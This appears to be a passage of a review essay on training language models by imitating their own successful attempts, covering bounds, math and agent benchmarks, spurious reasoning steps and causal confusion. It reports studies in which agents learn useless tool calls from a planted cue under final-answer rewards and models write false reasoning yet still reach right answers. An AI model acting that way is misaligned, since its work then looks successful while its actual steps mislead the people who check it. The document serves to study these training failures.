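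When a language model writes plain text, only its own choices determine what comes next. A perfect imitator would therefore reach the same situations as the successful trajectories, in the same proportions, and Russo concludes that M is 1. This is right for any single prompt, but across a set of prompts, filtering makes the hard ones rarer, and M becomes the overall pass rate divided by the pass rate on the hardest prompt. In the example with easy and hard tasks, that is 66.25% divided by 40%, or about 1.7. Weighting the kept attempts to restore each prompt's original share brings M back to 1.

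Even then, a useful guarantee requires a very small excess loss per token (a word or piece of a word), because Δ adds up over the whole attempt. Δ must be at most 0.02 to guarantee a pass rate within 10 percentage points of the perfect imitator's. For an attempt of 10,000 tokens, that allows an average excess loss of two millionths per token. At a thousandth per token, Δ is 10 and the bound exceeds 100 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees nothing, though the learner may still do well.

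Tools with unpredictable replies make M larger. In an invented example, an agent's search returns the right page 10% of the time. The agent passes 90% of its attempts when it gets the right page and 1% when it gets the wrong one. The wrong page appears in only 9% of the successful trajectories, but the learner will meet it in 90% of its new attempts, because copying the agent's choices doesn't change what the search returns. If the agent makes only one more decision after the search, M is 9.9, and the bound is about three times as loose as before. The learner could fit the training data closely and still be poor at recovering from a bad search.

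Russo's exact result still holds under this randomness. A perfect imitator would still do at least as well as the generator, but it would no longer pass every time because it cannot control some of the failures now.

### Does it work in practice?

The best evidence for this view comes from mathematics problems, where the conditions are easiest to meet. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared success filtering with reinforcement learning methods that also use failures. In each round of their filtering method, RAFT, they drew 1,024 problems from a collection of about 860,000. The current model wrote four answers to each problem, and they trained it on the correct ones. They tuned every method separately and tested the models on three mathematics benchmarks, averaging over 16 answers per problem.

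| Method | Trains on failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same problem. RAFT++ is success filtering with two additions from reinforcement learning. It reweights each token by how much its probability has changed since the model wrote the answer, and it limits how much that weight can change the model. With these additions, training on successes alone came within a point of GRPO on both models.

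RAFT++ adds two things to RAFT: it reweights old attempts to correct for their age, and it limits the size of each update. It raised the Qwen model's score by nearly four points over RAFT, which is some evidence against Russo's argument that old attempts are not out of date. But reweighting without the limit did worse than plain RAFT, so part of the benefit came from keeping each update small.

Xiong and colleagues also examined what failures contribute. On the LLaMA model, removing the problems on which every answer was wrong improved REINFORCE the most. Success filtering removes those problems automatically, since they leave nothing to imitate. But failures were also useful. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, then slowed down, and GRPO overtook it. By then the RAFT++ model's answers had become much less varied, and Xiong and colleagues think it had stopped exploring.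 Loosening the limit on probability increases preserved more variety and improved the later rounds.

Evidence from agents is more mixed. *daVinci-Agency* compared fine-tuning with and without the filter, using GLM-4.6 as generator, learner and checker. As checker, the model scored each code change against the one human programmers had made and kept those that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

| Benchmark | Before training | Without filter | With filter |
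|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (software bugs) | 0.608 | 0.090 | 0.618 |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| DS-1000 (data science code) | 0.522 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service) | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.169 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.421 |

The filter clearly matters. But the filtered model did worse than the original on two of the five benchmarks, and its average was higher only because of SciCode. Over the other four, the average fell from 0.49 to 0.48. The filtering procedure also gave the model the checker's comments and up to three chances to revise, so selection may not account for the whole difference.

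A model that perfectly imitated all its own attempts would not change. But GLM-4.6 lost more than five sixths of its score on software bugs after fine-tuning on unfiltered attempts, so selection can't have caused the loss. Either the fine-tuning was far from perfect imitation, or the training attempts differed from the tests in some way that mattered. The filtered model went through the same kind of fine-tuning, so its modest gain doesn't show that the theorem's guarantee applied to it.

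Training for longer doesn't reliably bring a model closer to the ideal. *T²PO* (2026) prepared agents for reinforcement learning with one pass of fine-tuning on high-scoring trajectories. Further passes kept lowering the training loss, but too many began to damage the model's original reasoning ability and made the later reinforcement learning less effective. Russo's ideal is the distribution of all the successful trajectories the generator could produce, and a model can fit a small sample of them ever more closely while moving away from that distribution.

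### Common and rare solutions

Critics of training on successes object that a model's range of solutions may narrow even as its success rate rises. They argue that repeated rounds favour correct solutions that were already common, until the model has only one way to approach a problem.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves two results behind this objection. Both concern reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model, rather than plain filtering. The first is a selection bias. A correct solution with probability p appears at least once in N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so training is more likely to reinforce common solutions. The second is a reinforcement bias. Even if training finds every correct solution, each gains probability in proportion to what it already had.

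Both have counterparts in success filtering. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 30% of the time and by a rare one 3% of the time, and otherwise fails. Exact filtering raises the common method to 91% and the rare one to 9%. The common method gains 61 percentage points and the rare one only 6, consistent with the reinforcement bias. But both become about three times as frequent, so the ratio between them stays at ten to one. Another exact round would change nothing, because every attempt now passes, so proportional gains alone don't eliminate rare solutions.

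Limited sampling can make a rare method disappear. In four attempts, the common method has a 76% chance of appearing at least once and the rare one 11%. Over many such problems, the rare methods would still make up about a tenth of the kept attempts, but the rare one will usually be missing on any particular problem. If training then lowers its probability, it is even less likely to appear in the next round. This resembles genetic drift, in which a small population loses rare gene variants by chance even when they are harmless.

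A model that can't tell problems apart loses rare solutions for another reason. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, study a simplified setting in which a model reasons by moving through a small network of states. Each path solves some questions of a given type, and the common path solves most of them, but the model is given only the question's type. They prove that repeated REINFORCE updates drive the probability of the rare paths towards zero. In their simulation, the common path solved about 73% of the questions. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning increased its use from 22% to 95% and cut use of valid rare paths from 8% to 2%.

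This doesn't contradict Russo, or Brun and Sun. If a policy must treat all questions of one type alike, it gets the highest average success by always taking the path that solves most of them, but it then fails the questions that only a rare path can solve. Bu and colleagues found that discarding questions the model already answers easily raised the use of valid rare paths to 17%, though it also left more invalid reasoning than ordinary filtering did.

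With real models, the loss appears when a developer allows many attempts at each problem. Gai and colleagues measured the share of problems that a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. A model trained with GRPO beat the original by 9.5 percentage points with one attempt and by 5.1 with 1,024, but fell 1.4 points behind with 3,072 and 3.8 behind with 8,192. GRPO uses failures as well as successes, so these figures don't measure the effect of filtering alone. But in experiments by Xiong and colleagues, training only on successes reduced variety faster than GRPO did.

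Russo's guarantee concerns the chance of passing on a single attempt, and that chance did rise. The lost variety matters if the developer plans to sample many answers or use the model as the next generator, since filtering can only select from what the generator still produces. Gai and colleagues reduced the loss of variety by rewarding correct answers less the more likely the model already was to write them, and by penalising unlikely wrong answers more heavily. Their model was 12.7 points ahead of the original with one attempt and 1.6 points ahead with 8,192 attempts.

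## The case that imitating success teaches useless steps and bad habits

If a model makes a mistake halfway through a problem, ignores it and still reaches the right answer, success filtering keeps the mistake in the training data, and fine-tuning trains the learner to write it. Critics argue that this does more harm than adding a few useless words, because the learner may come to treat the mistake as part of solving such problems.

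The main evidence for this case is now old. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) studied DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B, two small models far weaker than current ones. Later work has found similar useless steps in newer models and agents, but has mostly measured smaller effects.

### A wrong step in a right answer

One of their examples is a word problem. Betty wants a wallet that costs $100 and has half the money. Her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. How much more does she need? The model's solution runs as follows:

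1. The grandparents gave 2 × 15 = 30 dollars.
2. Betty received 30 + 15 = 45 dollars.
3. The total amount Betty needs is 100 × 2 = 200 dollars.
4. Betty needs 100 / 2 = 50 dollars in total.
5. She still needs 50 − 45 = 5 dollars.

The answer is right, but step 3 is false and no later step uses the 200. The solution passes because the checker tests only the final answer, 5.

Fine-tuning trains the learner to predict each step from the problem and all earlier steps, which for step 4 include the false one. Setlur and colleagues argue that the learner can therefore form a false causal link, in which the doubling helps cause the halving. They call steps like the doubling spurious, whether they are wrong or merely irrelevant. On a similar problem, the learner might double the price again and this time use the result, which here would have given 200 − 45 = 155. By this argument, collecting more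 solutions wouldn't help, because the checker can't detect spurious steps.

### More solutions to the same problems

Setlur and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions modelled on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and MATH, a collection of harder competition problems. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on these and had it attempt each problem 100 times. They kept up to four different correct solutions per problem, then trained a fresh copy of DeepSeek-Math-7B on them.

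The first results supported success filtering. Training on the model's own successes worked as well as training on twice as many problems solved by the stronger models, GPT-4 and Gemini. Part of the gain came from having several solutions to each problem, but even with one solution per problem, the self-generated ones did better by more than a percentage point. The pretrained model already gave self-generated solutions a higher probability, which makes them easier to fit, and Setlur and colleagues think that easier text leads to less memorising.

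They then held the number of problems at 8,000 or 16,000 and increased the number of correct solutions from 10,000 to 50,000, without the limit of four per problem. Beyond a certain point, the error rate stopped falling as solutions were added, and on GSM8K it rose.

Setlur and colleagues blamed spurious steps. To test this, they searched the generator's failed solutions for steps that usually led it to a wrong answer, then inserted those steps at random places in correct solutions. One altered solution, to a problem about a jar of marbles, correctly adds 6 and 10 to get 16, then adds an irrelevant 12 to get 28. It then returns to 16 and adds 25 to reach the correct answer of 41.

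The altered solutions all still ended in the right answer, so the checker would have passed them. But a model trained on them did worse than the generator and often wrote more steps of this kind. So training only on solutions with correct answers can lower a model's accuracy.

### Giving credit to each step

The proposed remedy is to judge steps separately. To judge a step, the developer has the model continue from that point several times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. The step's advantage is the chance of success after it minus the chance of success before it. With invented percentages, Betty's solution might look like this:

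| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| (before any step) | 70% | – |
| 1. Grandparents gave 30 | 75% | +5 points |
| 2. Received 45 | 80% | +5 points |
| 3. Needs 100 × 2 = 200 | 30% | −50 points |
| 4. Needs 100 / 2 = 50 | 90% | +60 points |
| 5. Still needs 5 | 100% | +10 points |

When Setlur and colleagues estimated the real advantages for this solution, a low value did pick out the spurious step.

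One method weights each step in the training loss by exp(advantage / β), where β sets how sharply the weights differ. With β at 0.3, step 3 in the table would get a weight of about 0.19 and step 4 about 7.4, while success filtering gives both a weight of 1.

Setlur and colleagues mostly used an indirect version, per-step DPO. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model on pairs of texts, raising the probability of the better text relative to the worse one. For the worse text, they took a failed solution and sampled five continuations from each step. They counted a step as recoverable if any of the five reached the right answer. They then cut the solution off just after the first step with the lowest recoverability estimate (the "first pit") and paired it with a correct solution. They prove that DPO has the same optimum as the weighted loss if the two texts share a beginning and differ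 only in the next step, and the developer chooses the pairs according to advantage. Their practical method approximates this.

Per-step DPO did as well as ordinary fine-tuning on eight times as many problems, or success filtering on about four times as many. The gain in accuracy was more modest. By the trends that Setlur and colleagues fitted, eight times the data lowers the error rate by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH, in relative terms. The gain also depended on how they used the failures. DPO on pairs of whole solutions, one correct and one incorrect, did no better than the model it started from, because it rewards bad steps in correct solutions and penalises good steps in failed ones.

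The eightfold gain also doesn't measure the harm done by spurious steps in successful attempts. The main version looked for bad steps only in failed solutions, so much of its advantage may come from information that filtering for success discards. When Setlur and colleagues also searched the correct solutions for bad steps, the error on MATH fell further at every dataset size they tested. Per-step training raised accuracy by more than six points in the model that had learned from the altered solutions.

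### Useless steps in newer models and agents

Agents that work on software have many chances to make mistakes before they pass. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) notes that the methods for building their training data rely on a pass-or-fail check of the final result and give no feedback on earlier steps.

In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the harm these mistakes do. They fine-tuned two models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, on attempts by the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B. The large model made errors such as asking to see lines 345 to 381 of a file that had only 380. Tao and colleagues repaired some of these automatically. When a step still produced an error message, they left it in the text but removed it from the training loss, so that the smaller models could learn to respond to the mistake without learning to make it. They kept steps in the loss when the error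 came from running tests or reproducing a bug, because such errors are a normal part of the work.

With this masking, the smaller model fixed 42.2% of real software bugs instead of 40.2%, and the larger model fixed 52.6% instead of 50.4%. Masking helped much less than imitating the large model, which accounts for most of the smaller model's rise from 7.6%. The results also don't isolate the effect of training on successful attempts, since about 4,000 of the 18,000 trajectories found the right file but failed to fix the bug. *Let It Flow* (2025) adopted the same kind of masking for its software agent, on the grounds that ordinary fine-tuning reinforces failed tool calls.

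In mathematics, the useless steps are often extra checks. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) examined correct solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. After reaching the answer, the model kept checking for an average of 1,511 tokens. A training method that gave credit to individual steps cut this to 614 tokens and achieved the best accuracy of the methods compared.

Needless checking also caused some failures, because the model sometimes changed a right result to a wrong one. Step-level credit reduced the rate of these reversals from 8.1% to 2.7%. But a different method that cut checking to 299 tokens, and also shortened the solving part, lost a lot of accuracy, so some steps that look redundant are useful.

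In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a false cue to see whether an agent would learn it. They used GRPO to train the agent on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The agent could search the web or run Python code, and its reward depended only on the final answer. In one run, every factual question began with a label that looked like an entry in a web index. The label had no bearing on whether a search would help.

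After training, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of GSM8K problems that carried the label and 0.9% of the same problems without it. Accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without, so a developer who looked only at final answers would hardly have noticed the extra searches. The agent could make a pointless search, ignore the result and still solve the problem.

Yang and colleagues removed the habit by having a second model judge each tool call and subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. The searches then fell to 0.2% with or without the label. The habit had formed only for a tool that the agent was learning to use well. Labels suggesting Python code had little or no such effect when attached to the mathematics problems, at which the agent had barely improved during training.

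These results support the claim that final-answer rewards can leave a useless action in place. They don't show that success filtering creates such an action, because Yang and colleagues planted the cue themselves and GRPO trains on failures as well as successes.

### Causal confusion

Setlur and colleagues connect spurious steps to an older problem in robotics and driving. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by predicting a human driver's actions from a view of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very well from the light, but when it drives, it brakes only if the light is already on. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and drives better.

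Causal confusion occurs when a learner mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. A typical sign is that extra information helps the learner predict the expert's actions but makes its own behaviour worse. De Haan and colleagues found this in Pong when they displayed the previous action on the screen. They also cite a driving experiment in which a network that saw the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that didn't. But it drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

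Their remedy uses the same logic as testing continuations from each step. They trained one network that could act on any chosen subset of its inputs, let it act with different subsets, and used the resulting rewards to find which inputs mattered. Predicting the demonstrations more accurately couldn't have identified those inputs, since the misleading inputs also predict the demonstrations well.

The problem persists in current robots. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common form, in which a learner that sees past observations repeats its previous action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) finds that each known form has needed its own fix, unless the developer can keep asking an expert for corrections. In one case the paper analyses, copying an input is the exact solution to the imitation problem, so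 no amount of data would remove the shortcut.

Some researchers instead attribute these failures to covariate shift, in which the learner's own errors take it into situations that the demonstrations never covered. Under either explanation, the failures can arise without success filtering. The demonstrations came from competent experts, and the brake light became misleading without anyone having to discard failed attempts.

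### Habits that work only on familiar paths

An agent's own routine can also create misleading cues. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding and demonstrate it in a small simulated maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, but can remember it, and has to travel to the matching goal at the far end. It earns 1 for the right goal, loses 1 for the wrong one and loses 0.1 for every step.

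A trained agent takes an upper route after a green signal and a lower route after a purple one. It then no longer needs the signal, because its location reveals which one it saw. Relying on location works until something moves the agent off its route. In the test version, a patch of ice in the middle pushes it from one route to the other.

Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, which learns only from the current policy's attempts. The agents' scores on the icy maze improved at first, then fell as they settled into their routes, while their scores on the normal maze stayed high. Agents trained with DQN, which also reuses old attempts, could still handle the icy maze when they had 100,000 stored experiences. With only the latest 10,000, which came from a few similar policies, they failed too. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze,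 though random noise didn't solve the problem in another environment.

That experiment doesn't select attempts by outcome, since PPO also learns from failures, but success filtering could produce the same ambiguity. Suppose a generator uses the signal to choose its route, then picks a goal at random at the end. Across all attempts, the route doesn't predict which goal the agent picks. Among the successes, the upper route always ends at the green goal and the lower route at the purple one, because the signal determines both the route and the correct goal. A learner trained on the successes could choose the goal by remembering the signal or by looking at its own location, but only remembering the signal works on ice.

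*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) found that advantages also help here. In three simple environments, agents trained with each action's expected return failed when they were off their usual paths, while agents trained with its advantage coped. An action's advantage is the difference between its expected return and the average for the alternatives, multiplied by the probability of not taking it. If an agent takes an action 99% of the time, the advantage is only 1% of that difference. A routine that already works therefore gets little further reinforcement, whereas success filtering keeps training on it at full weight.

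Using advantages doesn't change the exact average update, as Suau notes, so the benefit must come from the limited number of attempts in each batch. All this evidence comes from toy grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how far the effect extends to realistic settings. A language model that has gone through several rounds of success filtering may be at risk because its attempts become less varied, but these experiments don't test that.

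### Does filtering create the bad steps?

The experiment with inserted steps shows that spurious steps can do harm, but not that success filtering puts them in the training data. Setlur and colleagues took the steps from failed solutions because they usually led to wrong answers, so the filter would have removed most solutions that contained them.

Suppose a generator writes a needless doubling step in 20% of its attempts at a problem. Attempts with the step pass 50% of the time, and those without it pass 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, 820 pass, and 100 of those contain the step. Filtering for success has reduced the step from 20% of all attempts to about 12% of the kept ones. If the step had made no difference to passing, its share would have stayed at 20%. In either case, a model that accurately imitated the kept attempts would not use the step more often than the generator did.

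Filtering does create one dependence here. Among all attempts, the generator recovers from the doubling half the time, but among the kept ones it always recovers. This resembles the link Setlur and colleagues describe between a spurious step and the valid step that follows it. The link helps a perfect imitator, which learns to recover from the mistake every time. It becomes dangerous if the learner picks up the doubling, which is easy to copy, but doesn't learn to recover reliably on new problems.

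Inserted steps also differ from natural ones in whether they could have influenced what came next. When the generator wrote step 4 of Betty's solution, its input included step 3, so the false step may have influenced step 4. In an altered solution, the generator had written the next step before anyone inserted the spurious one. Inserted steps therefore resemble the brake light, which accompanies the next action without causing it, more closely than natural spurious steps do.

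A direct test would train one model on a random sample of the generator's solutions and another on only the successful ones, then count the spurious steps each writes on new problems. Setlur and colleagues didn't make that comparison. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) comes closer. It fine-tuned one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on 19,000 solutions with correct answers and another on 19,000 with wrong answers to the same problems. The second copy still scored 31.67 percentage points above the developer's instruction-tuned version on a competition test. But it did 5–10% worse than the first copy, which the paper attributes to flawed steps in the failed solutions. If that is right, filtering lowers the share of flawed steps, as the calculation predicts.

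The rise in error on GSM8K could have other causes too. The known answers came from GPT-4 and Gemini, and Setlur and colleagues assumed they were right. In one solution they present as correct, the hexadecimal number 1AB3 has sixteen binary digits instead of thirteen. Training on wrong answers like this teaches a model to make errors, whether or not its successful solutions contain spurious steps.

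### Why the safe-improvement theorem does not rule this out

Russo's theorem about perfect imitation of unlimited successes concerns only whether attempts pass, not their length or cost, so it allows for a lot of useless activity. If 1,500 tokens of extra checking don't affect whether an attempt passes, perfect imitation of the successes leaves that checking as common as before, even after many rounds.

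A fall in accuracy is harder to reconcile with the theorem, but Setlur and colleagues' experiments were far from meeting its conditions. Their largest set had 50,000 solutions to as few as 8,000 problems, about six per problem, and they measured error on new problems. Extra solutions to the same problems bring the model closer to ideal behaviour on those problems but don't fix its behaviour on others. Setlur and colleagues accept that a model that perfectly reproduced its training solutions would reach the right answers. They attribute the harm to imperfect copying, when the model writes the spurious step and then fails to continue as the training solution did.

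The theorem wouldn't apply to the altered solutions even with unlimited data, because the inserted steps made them different texts from the generator's own successes.

Another of their experiments shows that repeated training can teach a false cue even when the data contains no failed attempts and every step is correct and necessary. They gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 30,000 puzzles in which two paths lead out from a central point. The model had to write the path to a given endpoint. Only the first move is difficult, since the rest can be copied from the puzzle. The reliable way to find it is to trace the path back from the endpoint. Ordinary fine-tuning slowly taught the model to memorise the first move for each training puzzle, which doesn't help with new puzzles.

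Per-step DPO taught the model to solve new puzzles when it began after 60 or 200 rounds of ordinary fine-tuning, but it didn't help when it began after 580. By then the model could complete the training puzzles from memory, so the memorised move had a high estimated chance of success and the method didn't discourage it. Step-level credit can therefore fail in the same way as a check on the final answer if the developer estimates it on problems the model has already memorised.

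Fresh attempts should reduce the problem. Brun and Sun's proof that repeated filtering reaches the best policy assumes that each round uses the latest policy's successes, rather than making more passes over a fixed set. Xiong and colleagues came closer to meeting that assumption by having the current model answer newly drawn problems in every round. Training on successes alone then nearly matched the best method that also used failures. This is evidence against the strong claim that imitating success must eventually make a model worse. It doesn't prove that repetition caused the earlier decline, because the two studies also used different models and problems.

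## The case that the source of the attempts matters more than the filter

A model's successful and failed attempts share its style, its usual methods and many of its faults. If a learner mostly picks up these shared features, the choice of which model generates the attempts matters more than the filter, and most of the learner's false connections would arise even without filtering. Slinko and colleagues' results with software agents fit this account, because imitating a stronger model helped the agents far more than filtering out that model's failures did.

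The filtering formula shows how failed attempts can be worth imitating. Training on failures multiplies each action's frequency by (1 − Q)/(1 − V), where Q is the chance of passing after that action and V is the average chance. In the earlier example of hard tasks, the generator passes 40% of the time and a perfect imitator of its successes passes 50%. A perfect imitator of its failures passes 33%, because it checks its work a third of the time, while the generator checks half the time.

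If a weaker learner passes only 10% of these tasks before training, imitating either set would improve it a lot, and the choice of set would matter less than having the generator's attempts at all. But if the learner is the generator, it starts at 40%, and imitating its own failures makes it worse.

### Training on wrong answers

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, fine-tuned models on solutions that all ended in wrong answers. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT, a 27-billion-parameter model, write 64 solutions to each training problem. If a problem had solutions with both correct and wrong final answers, they randomly picked one of each. The correct solutions formed one training set and the wrong ones another. A third set contained the human-written solutions that come with the problems.

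The tests were MATH and GSM8K, the two mathematics collections that Setlur and colleagues used; MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks; and Countdown, which has no human solutions and requires the model to combine given numbers to reach a target. Each training set had about 6,000 solutions for MATH and 7,131 for Countdown, but only 594 for GSM8K and 354 for MBPP. The learners were small models, much weaker than current ones. Each figure in the table is the learner's best test score during training, in percent.

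| Test | Learner | Human solutions | Gemma, wrong answers | Gemma, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 43 | 49 |
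| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | – | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 18 | 34 |

Training on wrong solutions from Gemma beat training on correct solutions from people in seven of the nine comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. The exceptions are Qwen on the two mathematics tests, where it already scored 53% and 69% without this training.

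Comparing people's solutions with Gemma's shows the effect of the source, and comparing Gemma's correct solutions with its wrong ones shows the effect of the filter. The filter's effect varies a lot. Where training on wrong solutions did better, the difference was one or two points, which is within chance for tests of this size. On Countdown, training on correct solutions did better by 16 to 20 points, far more than chance would produce. A Countdown answer needs an exact sequence of operations, so a wrong attempt contains less that the learner can reuse.

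Correct solutions also did better when the learner had written the solutions itself, as is usual in rejection-sampling fine-tuning. On MATH, they led by 19% to 15% for the small Gemma model, 23% to 20% for Llama and 55% to 54% for Qwen. These gaps are small but in the direction the calculation predicts. When the learner has no stronger model to learn from, more of the possible gain has to come from the filter.

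### Familiar text and partly right reasoning

Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations for the value of wrong solutions. One is that text written by a language model is closer than human text to what the model being trained would write, and so easier to learn from. At the start of training on MATH, the small Gemma model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) was 0.86 on the human solutions and about 0.58 on both sets of solutions from the larger Gemma.

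To test this explanation, Chandra and colleagues had the larger Gemma reword the human solutions while keeping them correct. The reworded versions raised the small Gemma's best score from 17% to 20%. For a 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the score rose from 30% to 37%, higher than the 34% it reached with the larger model's own correct solutions. However, the rewording made the text only slightly more predictable, lowering its perplexity, a standard measure of unpredictability, from 3.996 to 3.873. In the example they print, the reworded solution also ends with a standard "Final Answer" line that the human one lacks, so some of the gain may come from learning the expected format.

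Their other explanation is that many solutions with wrong answers are mostly right. They read ten solutions with wrong answers and ten with correct answers, all by the larger Gemma. Six of the first group had only minor problems, while four of the second had seriously flawed reasoning. One problem asks how many ways a student can choose four courses from six, if English and at least one of two mathematics courses must be among them. One solution split the problem into the right three cases but miscounted two of them, giving the wrong answer, 3 + 6 + 6 = 15. Another counted the same case three times and reached the correct answer, 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, by luck. The checker would keep the solution that was right by luck and discard the other, even though the discarded one is a better example to learn from.

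A further experiment shows that familiar style isn't enough. Chandra and colleagues asked the larger Gemma for solutions that were wrong throughout, with made-up formulas. One multiplies by the square root of 24 to work out how many lemons a recipe needs. They mixed these solutions into the correct set in increasing proportions and trained the small Gemma on each mixture. Its best score on MATH fell from 23% with no wrong solutions to 18% when a quarter were wrong, 14% when half were and 8% when all were. The loss at the start of training was almost the same for every set, so the sets were about equally familiar to the small Gemma and the fall in accuracy came from the reasoning.

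Filtering for success therefore matters little when a generator's failures are near misses, and matters more when they are thoroughly wrong. *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, where training on failures did only modest harm, is closer to the near-miss case.

### False reasoning before a right answer

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) measures how much false reasoning harms the learner when the final answer is right. It uses three question sets that a model answers from a supplied text: CoTemp, about events that overlap in time; MARCO, real Bing queries; and bAbI, short logic exercises.

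A program wrote a two-step trace for each training question, naming the type of question and then the fact in the text that answers it. In one version, both steps were correct. In the other, the program was written to name a wrong type and an irrelevant fact. The final answer was correct in both versions, so a filter that checked only the answer would have kept every example. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly after training.

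| Task | Learner | No trace | True trace | False trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

The best choice depended on the task. For the two small models, false traces worked best on CoTemp, true traces worked best on MARCO, and omitting the trace worked best on bAbI. The larger Llama, however, did better on CoTemp with true traces than with false ones.

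The learners did copy the false reasoning. For example, when asked where a person worked while also employed at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966, the small Llama trained on false traces cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, then correctly answered the History Museum of Armenia. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that such models learn the form of a trace but not its meaning. The result supports the critics' claim that training on correct answers can teach a model to write false steps, but not their claim that those steps must lower its accuracy.

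The source of the trace mattered too. On CoTemp, Bhambri and colleagues also trained models on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, keeping only attempts with correct answers. In three of the four models they tried, R1's long, meandering traces gave the highest accuracy and the program's short, verified traces gave the lowest. Both sets led to correct answers, so the difference came from how the generator reasoned and wrote.

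### False steps and useless steps without a filter

Finding a false step in a model's correct solution doesn't show that the training data contained such steps. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on iGSM, a set of computer-generated school mathematics problems. A program wrote the training solutions, which were all valid and had no unnecessary steps, so there were no failed attempts to discard.

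The model trained on problems of up to 15 operations. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid solution. That share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23, while accuracy fell from 98.8% to 58.0%. At 23 operations, more than half of the invalid solutions had flawless grammar and arithmetic, and their errors could be found only by comparing them with the problem. For example, a problem might describe a marsh with 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands, so a step that should use the number of glands per manatee gets the same result if it uses the number of manatees.

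These false steps came from giving the model problems beyond those it had trained on, but useless steps could come from the source of the training solutions. Puduppully and colleagues trained another copy of the model on solutions that calculated every quantity in the problem, needed or not. On problems requiring 15 operations, 99.9% of the original model's solutions had no unnecessary steps, compared with 40% of the new model's. Since 38% of the problems had nothing unnecessary to calculate, the new model was adding unnecessary steps to almost every problem that allowed them.

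The training questions also taught the original model a false connection. Every one asked for the quantity at the end of the chain of calculations. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about a randomly chosen quantity instead, the model sometimes kept calculating towards the old endpoint. On problems with 20 operations, the share of correct solutions that included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. The model had partly learned to calculate to the end of the chain instead of calculating what the question asked for, and the two rules had always given the same answer in training.

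Puduppully and colleagues also found that false reasoning stops being harmless on longer problems. A model trained on solutions copied from unrelated problems still answered 82% of problems with up to 15 operations correctly. At 20 operations it got only 17%, about the same as always answering zero, while the model trained on valid solutions got 83%. Bhambri and colleagues used easy questions, so their study may understate the harm that false traces do on harder ones.

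### Filtering a model with a planted fault

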